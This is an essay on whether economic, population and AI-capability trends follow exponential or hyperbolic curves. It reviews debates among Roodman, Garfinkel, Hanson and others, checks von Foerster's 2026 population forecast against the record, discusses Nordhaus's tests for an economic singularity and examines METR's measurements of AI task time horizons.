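| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1600 |
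|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 0.031% | 0.12% |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.037% |

With a population of 300 million, the top of the database's range, the acceleration disappears. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, provisionally accepted that the figure for the year 1 is too uncertain to show a change in growth. He thinks this mostly leaves people with whichever theory they found more plausible beforehand, and he still favours continuous acceleration.

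Estimates of income are no more certain. Angus Maddison, whose figures are the basis of Roodman's series, estimates that world income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rose strongly by 1500. DeLong's method gives a strong rise in the first thousand years and little change in the next five hundred.

### The farming era on its own

Garfinkel reran Kremer's comparison of population size with growth, using the equation

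(dP/dt)/P = aP^b

where P is population and b is the same as Roodman's B, or r − 1. Exponential growth means b = 0, and any b above 0 gives a hyperbola. He began in 10,000 BC and added data points one at a time. His estimate of b was not reliably above zero until about 1750, although it was reliably below 1. For the data up to 1700, the range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

If longer intervals get more weight, which is reasonable because the data points are unevenly spaced, b is reliably above zero for most of the record. But Garfinkel found that this came mainly from a single data point, for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when people were first taking up farming. When he removed it, b was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

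Kremer's result is much stronger for the full record, which includes the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that this is little evidence about earlier growth, since almost any series with a lasting rise in its growth rate produces a positive b. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, the regression would still produce a positive b, even though the growth rate was constant within each period.

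This is a good reason to distrust the long hyperbola, but it isn't evidence for steady growth, because a range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both exponential growth and a hyperbola with r = 1.5. Roodman made a similar point in reply to Garfinkel. Garfinkel spends much of his text on whether growth was proportional to population (b = 1), as Kremer had found. Roodman thinks the important question is whether b is above zero, because a curve with b = 0.55 also reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

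Archaeology offers some evidence that doesn't come from the old population tables. Researchers use radiocarbon to date human remains, charcoal and other deposits from a region, then count how many belong to each period. After they correct for the older material that has been lost, more deposits suggest more people. Most of the regional graphs that Garfinkel examined show a short, very large spike, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a long stretch in which population was flat or fell. Over the few thousand years around each spike, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500.

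A smooth hyperbola would not produce early bursts and then stagnation. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Christiano gave it less weight. He doubted that counts of deposits can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also pointed out that two curves joined at a convenient date will fit almost any noisy series. Garfinkel read the patterns off published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the data cannot help settle the question.

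Farming spread at different times in different places, so sudden jumps in each region could add up to a gradual acceleration for the world. Regional jumps are therefore better evidence against Kremer's mechanism, in which growth comes from a slowly rising number of inventors, than against a smooth curve for world population.

### What counts as a good fit

Roodman's other complaint was that hardly anyone in this debate says what a bad fit would look like. A forecaster can always write

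y = f(t) + e

where f is the proposed curve and e is whatever the curve fails to explain. With no restriction on e, every curve fits, and Roodman gives the skyline of Manhattan as an example. A real test has to say how the errors should behave. Usually this means that they average zero and that one error doesn't help to predict the next. If someone fits an S-curve that levels off in 1950 and population keeps rising, all the later errors are positive, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape.

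Roodman applied this standard to his own model of output. To test the figure for 1820, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in 95% of them. He repeated the test for 13 other dates between 1600 and 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 also came out above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were surprisingly low.

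If the model were right, the 14 results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100%, with no pattern from one to the next. A run of three above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among them only about 1% of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. This test is stricter than his comparison with simulations that begin in 10,000 BCE, because each forecast starts from the last known level of output and has much less room to drift.

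A change of era would look like a burst of unexpectedly fast growth followed by unexpectedly steady growth. Roodman told Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". He still sees a gap in the episodic view, since he knows of no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. Garfinkel replied that economists have several models with abrupt transitions. In one type, a small industrial sector grows faster than agriculture and eventually overtakes it, which raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

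Christiano objected to Hanson's eras on different grounds. He argued that a model with more adjustable constants will fit better even if it is wrong, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra constants. He added that people single out three exponentials because of a traditional story about revolutions, and that this story is no more reliable than the ancient data that Garfinkel rejects.

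Each of Hanson's versions has eight constants, and a general hyperbola has three. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common statistical penalty for extra constants, five more are justified for 54 data points if they reduce the typical error by about a sixth. Hanson's reduce it by more than four-fifths, so his versions still score better than the smooth hyperbola after the penalty. But that calculation treats the errors as independent, and Hanson reports that output drifts above and below his curve for centuries at a time. He also compared his model with a hyperbola that has no random shocks, which is easier to beat than Roodman's, which includes them. Christiano expects that Roodman's model would fit better than separate exponentials if both allowed for shocks and measurement error, but nobody in the exchange made that comparison.

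### Why the starting year moves the date

Researchers who later refitted the record disagree about its basic shape. Ron Nielsen finds hyperbolic growth with no take-off at the Industrial Revolution. The physicist Victor Yakovenko finds exponential growth at first and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030.

The choice of period can produce differences of this kind. On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity is

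1/(B × current growth rate)

Unlike the current growth rate, B depends on where the record begins, because it measures how steeply growth has risen with size over the whole period. A rough calculation with the standard population figures shows how much the starting date matters. In 1968 the population was about 3.5 billion and growing at 2.1% a year. A line to that point from 10,000 BC, when the population was 4 million and growing at 0.037% a year, gives B = 0.6 and an infinite population in 2048. A line from the year 1, when the population was 170 million and growing at 0.073% a year, gives B = 1.1 and an infinite population in 2011.

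The later start gives an earlier date because it leaves out a long period in which the growth rate hardly changed. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, population rose more than 40-fold while the growth rate only doubled, which makes B about 0.2. If history consists of eras, it has no single true B that a longer record could reveal, and the estimate depends on how much of each era the forecaster includes.

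Roodman's results for world output vary in a similar way:

| First year of data | Spacing of data after 1950 | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

The spacing of the data after 1950 matters more here than the first 990,000 years. Yearly figures include short-term swings in which fast growth tends to follow slow growth and vice versa, and Roodman suspects these swings lower B. He mildly prefers the third row.

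To test how errors in the ancient data affect the forecast, Roodman lowered all the early figures in proportion to their uncertainty and then raised them. The projected date moved only to 2050 and 2043, so the forecast depends little on the general level of the early estimates. But he moved all the figures in the same direction each time, so the test doesn't cover a large error in the year 1 figure alone, which could create or remove an acceleration.

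The formula also shows how much Roodman's date depends on growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. With B at 0.55, the economy would have to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. Its growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. At that rate, and ignoring random shocks, the same B gives a date near 2069. Someone who thinks the steady growth of recent decades is a new era would not expect the economy to reach infinity at any date.

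### A single event, or one of several

Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how economies grow, which he calls a phase transition. Most prominent economic historians he has read agree. Earlier growth came largely from clearing land, spreading crops and widening trade. People got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, burning them or feeding them to animals, and this loosely limited production until they turned to fossil fuels.

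The change was also local. Britain and its neighbours produced most of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times Britain's population and comparable technology, is usually thought to have made little technical progress. China's population surged in the eighteenth century, but Garfinkel attributes this mainly to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grow on poor land. He cites an estimate that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by a quarter, which is hard to explain if population drives invention.

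Christiano replied that a gap of a few centuries is small for a model covering ten thousand years. He estimated that someone applying Roodman's model in the year 1000 would have been uncertain about the timing of industrialisation by 500 to 1,000 years, so China might have followed soon after Europe. He also thought Garfinkel had listed too many differences between farming and industrial societies, because seven separate influences on growth would produce a gradual change unless something made them shift together. These replies are fair, but a model that allows for errors of several centuries gets little support from matching the date of the Industrial Revolution, and it is little help in predicting whether the next acceleration will come this century.

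Even if growth comes in eras, the past doesn't rule out an explosion. In Hanson's three-term version, output grew about 480-fold under hunting before the growth rate rose 250-fold, and about 190-fold under farming before it rose 140-fold. Those steps correspond to a B of about 0.9, so the growth rate rises with output roughly as steeply as in Kremer's hyperbola. Roodman observes that Hanson could have extended the sequence. If each era brings a similar number of doublings and is 150 times faster than the last, each lasts less than 1% as long as the one before. An endless series of such eras would take a finite amount of time, so output would reach infinity on a definite date. Hanson doesn't say how many more eras are possible, but he thinks growth that fast would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades.

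In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch, over five years, to doubling every month or faster, which he thinks will be a clear test of his model. Garfinkel says that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though the exact number depends on their prior assumptions. Two jumps are too few to show when a third would come, and the third would need a different source of workers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that population cannot double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour.

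## How past extrapolations turned out

In early October 2026, five weeks before von Foerster's curve reaches infinity, the world has about 8.3 billion people by United Nations estimates. His formula gives about 1.8 trillion, so the forecast has failed, though for more than thirty years its numbers looked too low.

### Population against the 1960 curve

With population N in billions and t as the calendar year, the 1960 fit is

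N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

According to Johansen and Sornette, population reached 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987, ahead of the curve's dates of 1964, 1980 and 1989. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-up articles from *Science*: James Serrin's 1975 article on whether doomsday was on target, and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between the curve's publication and the predicted date. Population fell behind the curve soon afterwards.

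Comparing growth rates reveals the failure of a forecast like this much earlier than comparing totals. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% on the curve. Between 1974 and 1987, it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.1% on the curve. The yearly rate had peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s, whereas on the curve it keeps rising, to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. So when Umpleby's article appeared, population had been growing too slowly for more than a decade, and it was still above the curve only because of the lead it had built up earlier.

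Even with the singularity moved to 2032, the end of von Foerster's margin of error, his forecast still gives about 15 billion people for 2020, which is far too many. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that a hyperbola with q = 1.17 and a date around 2100 fits the newer figures reasonably well. A later date does fit the recent slowdown better, but it misses the earlier acceleration. If the 2100 curve passes through the actual population of 2020, it gives 4.1 billion for 1960, over a third too many.

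### Richer people had fewer children

Vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water kept more children alive in the decades after the Second World War, while parents in most poor countries went on having large families, which pushed population above the curve. Birth rates then fell too, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today, by United Nations estimates. Population is still growing mainly because the large generations born earlier are now having children, and because people live longer.

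The fall in births broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. For most of history, a family with more food raised more children. As incomes and schooling rose, the relationship reversed. Parents who expected their children to survive needed fewer births to reach the family size they wanted. Children who stayed at school cost more and earned nothing. Women with more education could earn more, so their families lost more income when they spent time away from work, and contraception made it easier to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population.

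Von Foerster was right that people could control population growth themselves. Time quoted him as saying there was "no need to wait until an external mechanism influences human activity". Families are now roughly the size his "peoplo-stat" was meant to bring about, mostly because couples made their own decisions.

Scarcity had little to do with the slowdown in population growth. Birth rates fell earliest in rich countries, and food became cheaper while the world's growth rate was falling. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* cites a 75% fall in the real price of food over half a century. *End of the world in 2026?* faults the 1960 model for leaving out finite resources, which is the usual reason for preferring a logistic curve. A logistic curve may fit the slowdown well even if finite resources didn't cause it, but then its ceiling doesn't show how many people the Earth can feed.

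### What kind of static projection failed

The break is the strongest evidence for the critics' claim that growth changes people's decisions. In von Foerster's equation, the growth rate rises with population. After the late 1960s, the actual growth rate fell as population rose, which no positive value of his exponent allows. The relationship reversed because of the prosperity that earlier growth had helped to create.

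It also supports the objection to using a single variable, but only from when output began to rise without increasing the population.

There is less evidence that the brake on population growth was too weak for anyone to see beforehand. French birth rates had begun to fall in the eighteenth century, and by 1960 demographers had long been describing the same change across Europe. The brake was hidden only in the world total, because countries at an earlier stage of this change dominated that figure. Johansen and Sornette defend the use of totals by comparing society to a material under stress, whose failure engineers can predict better by adding up all the signs of damage than by studying each small crack. For population, the details turned out to matter more. A 1958 United Nations report, which worked region by region, projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the actual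 figure than the hyperbola's 6.9 billion. Some of that accuracy may have come from errors that cancelled out, but the method at least allowed fertility to fall in one region after another.

### How defenders read the slowdown

Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the singularity was in effect cancelled around 1960, when the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking after millennia of decline. He explains both the acceleration and its end with a feedback loop. More money used to mean more food, more people and therefore more inventors, whose inventions produced more money. Once population stopped keeping pace with wealth, industrial machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but they didn't invent anything. He suggests that AI could restore the link, because people could spend money on machines that do research. Growth could then become hyperbolic again until it reached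 some other limit.

This explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and its end, but the timing fits poorly. Someone born in 1970 was unlikely to be doing research before the 1990s, so falling birth rates cannot have reduced the number of working inventors in the 1970s, when productivity growth in the United States was already slowing and American baby boomers were entering the workforce. Alexander accounts for part of this by noting that most inventions come from a few advanced countries whose populations levelled off earlier, that a growing share of people there became researchers, and that good ideas were getting harder to find. But relying more on the difficulty of finding ideas leaves less of the slowdown for birth rates to explain.

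The two causes lead to different expectations. If a shortage of researchers ended the acceleration, a large increase in automated research should bring it back. If AI systems came to do much of the world's research but output grew no faster for many years, that would count heavily against Alexander's account. Faster growth would support it but wouldn't prove that the birth rate caused the earlier slowdown.

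Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels who wrote *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, thinks hyperbolic growth has shifted from population to a different quantity. He borrows from biology the idea that organisms do best by having many offspring quickly when conditions are dangerous, and by having few and investing in each when conditions are safe. He argues that as life became safer, people switched to the second strategy and put their resources into health, education and longer lives. Healthier, better-educated people have more to contribute to invention, so the feedback between people and technology could continue without population growth. Heylighen expects a transition around 2040, give or take a decade or two.

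He accepts that "human potential" is hard to measure but says that technology should still follow a hyperbola, which productivity indices could reveal. His idea is therefore testable, and the American evidence is against it so far, since productivity growth there peaked in the 1950s. A defender could look for the acceleration in other countries or blame bad statistics, but would then have to say in advance which figures should show it. Common measures of human development, such as years of schooling and child survival rates, are also unlikely to follow a hyperbola because they have natural limits.

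Heylighen's own examples show that a series can stop accelerating. He traces the time needed to travel round the world from Magellan's two years to two weeks by aeroplane in 1945 and less than a day by supersonic aircraft. But airlines retired Concorde, the last supersonic passenger jet, in 2003. His figures for communication, which run from 0.03 bits per second for a letter carried on horseback to billions for fibre-optic cables, have held up far better. The two series suggest that acceleration in one technology is a poor guide to acceleration in another.

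Johansen and Sornette treat the slowdown as the expected rounding-off before a change of regime. It occupies only the last 4% of the period they studied, but on a hyperbola that 4% contains an unlimited number of doublings. Population therefore left the curve before most of the growth the curve predicts.

In the simple version of their fit, population grows by about 84% between 1998 and 2020, but it grew by about 32%. Their curve for the Dow Jones index, which was then near 11,000, reaches 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. The curve reaches 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt" as the singularity approached.

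The claim about a new regime is vaguer, but it can still be checked by 2062, the end of their range for the date. If the economy keeps growing at a few per cent a year until then and population levels off gradually, the abrupt transition they describe will not have happened.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks whether improvements in information technology are about to push economic growth above 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. He sought signs that would appear before any singularity arrived. He revised the paper from a 2015 draft and published it in 2021.

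His model has a slowly growing supply of labour and one kind of capital, K, which stands for computers and software. The quality of that capital, A, improves at a constant rate h. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital.

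If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck. Better computers make less and less difference, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it stays above 1, firms rely more and more on capital, whose share of income approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality:

Y = cAK

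Here c is a constant. Suppose people invest a fraction s of output, and ignore wear and tear. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K, which equals scA. Since output depends on both capital and quality, its growth rate is

h + scA

A grows exponentially, so the growth rate of output does too, and output grows roughly doubly exponentially. Nordhaus's singularity is therefore a threshold on an accelerating curve, and output in his equations doesn't become infinite in finite time.

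In his example, labour is fixed, the quality of capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, and then growth explodes after about 70 years. In year 80, wages rise by 200% even though workers receive a tiny share of income, because the economy is expanding so fast.

Nordhaus first considered whether growth could accelerate because consumers spend a rising share of their money on goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. In data on 89 kinds of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose as its prices fell. Overall, shifts in spending slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even if spending had shifted toward the goods whose prices fell fastest, growth would still have had a limit, because total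 consumption can grow no faster than its fastest-growing part.

He then tested six signs on the production side, using American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
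| More of national income going to capital | Share rising by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960, almost flat recently | Negative |
| Information capital a growing part of all capital | Rising, although computer equipment's share had slipped | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

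In his last test, Nordhaus examines a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of what digital technology does. He agrees that the statistics understate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if other industries were using much better computing that went unmeasured, they would appear to produce more from the same inputs, and he found no general sign of that.

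For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trend to estimate when it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century. These dates are also static projections. In his model, capital's share rises faster as growth speeds up, so extending the past rate gives too late a date if his theory of the singularity is right. The tests are good evidence that no general acceleration had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin, especially if it depends on machines first reaching some level of ability.

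### The same tests in 2026

A group led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson now updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators for the American economy, including three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. Its edition of 1 July 2026 finds "no decisive evidence of transformation".

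The researchers dropped two of the others because they are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Nordhaus's limiting equation, Y = cAK, supports dropping the ratio. As A rises, each machine produces more, so capital falls relative to output unless statisticians fully adjust capital for quality. His negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

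| Rating in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy use |

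Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates that indicator neutral in another, undated edition.

The researchers rate each series by estimating its straight-line trend and typical fluctuations, usually from 1997 to 2019 data. They then simulate what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the fluctuations had continued. They count actual figures as strong evidence if they fall in the top 5% of simulated results, and as mild evidence if they fall in the next 15%.

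Six of the 12 indicators landed in those groups, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent. But several of the six measure nearly the same thing, and because the simulated trend stops in 2010, a series can earn a high rating just by continuing its old rise. The researchers say both indicators rated strong are following their historical upward trends. A "strong evidence" rating means the change has lasted, which a singularity requires, but not that it is speeding up. The indicators that directly measure faster growth are all rated neutral.

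Brynjolfsson is more optimistic about productivity. He estimates that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks firms have finished an early period of investing in AI and are starting to see the benefits, but says it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this.

The think tank CSIS doubts that technology caused the rise in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson reports. Its *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output has grown at about its earlier pace, while annual growth in labour input is about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, a drop as large as the rise in productivity growth. Firms could be shedding surplus hours left over from a downturn, which raises output per hour without any new technology. CSIS adds that growth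 in capital has also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a boom driven by new machines. Either way, 2.7% is far below 20%. Several years of rising productivity growth, with output accelerating too, would be much better evidence.

### The better record of cost curves

Extrapolation has worked much better for the cost of individual technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested it on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to only the data available in some past year, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every technology and possible starting year gives far more tests than a single history of world population can.

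One study compared several rules for forecasting the cost of technologies. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which an aeronautical engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, so total production doubles at regular intervals. Their predictions would differ if production growth slowed, because Wright's law would then predict a slower fall in costs. A forecast based only on time therefore assumes that production will keep growing at its usual rate.

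Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The square root of the logarithmic error rose roughly linearly, by about 2.5% a year, so the logarithmic error itself grew more than proportionally with the number of years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, turned this into a forecast with a stated range of error. They applied a version of Moore's law with random shocks to 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the logarithm of cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a shock of typical size v. Someone who estimates the average from m past yearly changes and forecasts n years ahead should expect a typical error of

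v√(n + n²/m)

The first term inside the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year, so this term eventually becomes the larger one. If v is 0.1, or about 10%, and the forecaster has five past changes to work with, the forecast cost is typically off by a factor of 1.7 after ten years and 2.7 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond also include shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, which widen the range. When they divided each hindcast's error by the expected size from their formula, the results for very different technologies had nearly the same distribution.

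This static projection comes with a measure of how far to trust it. A hyperbolic projection can't have such an orderly measure, because an error of a few years in the singularity date matters little in the middle of the record but ruins the forecast at the end, the part readers care about. Moving von Foerster's date from 2026 to 2032 changes the figure for 2020 by a factor of 1.8, and the gap between the two curves grows without limit as 2026 approaches.

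The good results come from a sample that favors successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no significant improvement, and people keep better records of products that succeed. The record therefore shows that a technology whose cost has been falling steadily will probably keep getting cheaper for a while, but not that any given technology will start getting cheaper.

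The cost of a technology is also easier to forecast than its effects. Nordhaus finds that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than in the middle. He also reports that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 93 quadrillion operations per second, and that top speeds had been rising by 82% a year. At that rate, a machine would reach a quintillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, in about 2020. (He wrote 2017, apparently by mistake.) Frontier, in Tennessee, was the first to reach that speed on the standard benchmark, in 2022. The extrapolation was only two years off, but it did not predict what people would be able to do with such a machine.

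## Whether AI measurements point to a singularity

Computing speed doesn't measure what AI can do, so many forecasters now extrapolate measures of AI ability instead. The best known is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon has grown at least exponentially since 2019, and some people see signs of hyperbolic growth.

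### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A much harder one, achieving a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

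METR hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Every AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are constants. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

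Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour then has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, 36% for a two-hour task and 12% for a ten-hour task.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

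### A shorter doubling time for later starting years

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

METR (2026) repeated the exercise in January with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The writer Dror Poleg later calculated similar figures from METR's results for 26 models.

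| Estimate | Doubling time since 2019 (days) | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 207 | – | – |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |
| Poleg, models to April 2026 | 188 | 129 | – |

(The new tasks have no results for models from before 2023, so METR used the old ones for those years.)

Doubling times are shorter when the trend is measured from a later starting year. Either hyperbolic growth or a single switch from slower to faster exponential growth would produce this pattern, and with only a few leading models a year, there is too little data to tell which occurred.

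The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the period since 2023, switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though the models measured were largely the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR prefers the new tasks but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

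For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fits much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. This comparison leaves out most of the period in which growth seems to have been fastest, so it is better evidence about the early trend than the present one.

### Horizons longer than the tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, the best models could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

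When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

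Errors of this size affect projected dates less than the horizons themselves, since lowering a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, or roughly two months at the recent pace. They matter more for the shape of the curve, because they mainly affect the newest models, where a hyperbola's upward bend would show. Leaving out the models with the highest horizons could hide any acceleration. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours, then extends the trend line to tasks that take a working year.

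METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

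The static projection has so far been too slow. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their original trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027.

### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

In 2025, a contributor to an online forum argued that METR's data already showed a hyperbola. He fitted

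H = C/(t* − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, and found much smaller errors than with an exponential. For q = 1, the horizon became infinite within months.

Another contributor checked the code and found that the first contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then compared the two curves' errors in the horizons themselves. This put the exponential at a disadvantage.

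The difference is large because METR's horizons at that time ran from two seconds to more than two hours. On the raw values, missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% counts for more than missing both 2023 versions of GPT-4 completely. A curve fitted to raw values therefore mostly follows the latest models. On logarithms, an error of 10% counts the same for every model. Either method is reasonable, but a fair comparison has to use the same one for both curves:

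| Fitted to | Error of exponential | Error of hyperbola (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw horizons | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Logarithms of horizons | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The exponential has the smaller error in both rows. The original post had compared the exponential's 1.29 with the hyperbola's 0.209. Its author accepted the correction and added it to his post.

There had been a warning in the original results. As the author raised q, the hyperbola's fit kept improving until q reached 40. Because q = 1/(r − 1), that means r = 1.025, which is almost exponential. He nevertheless considered only values up to 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. That choice largely determined his dates:

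| q | r | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

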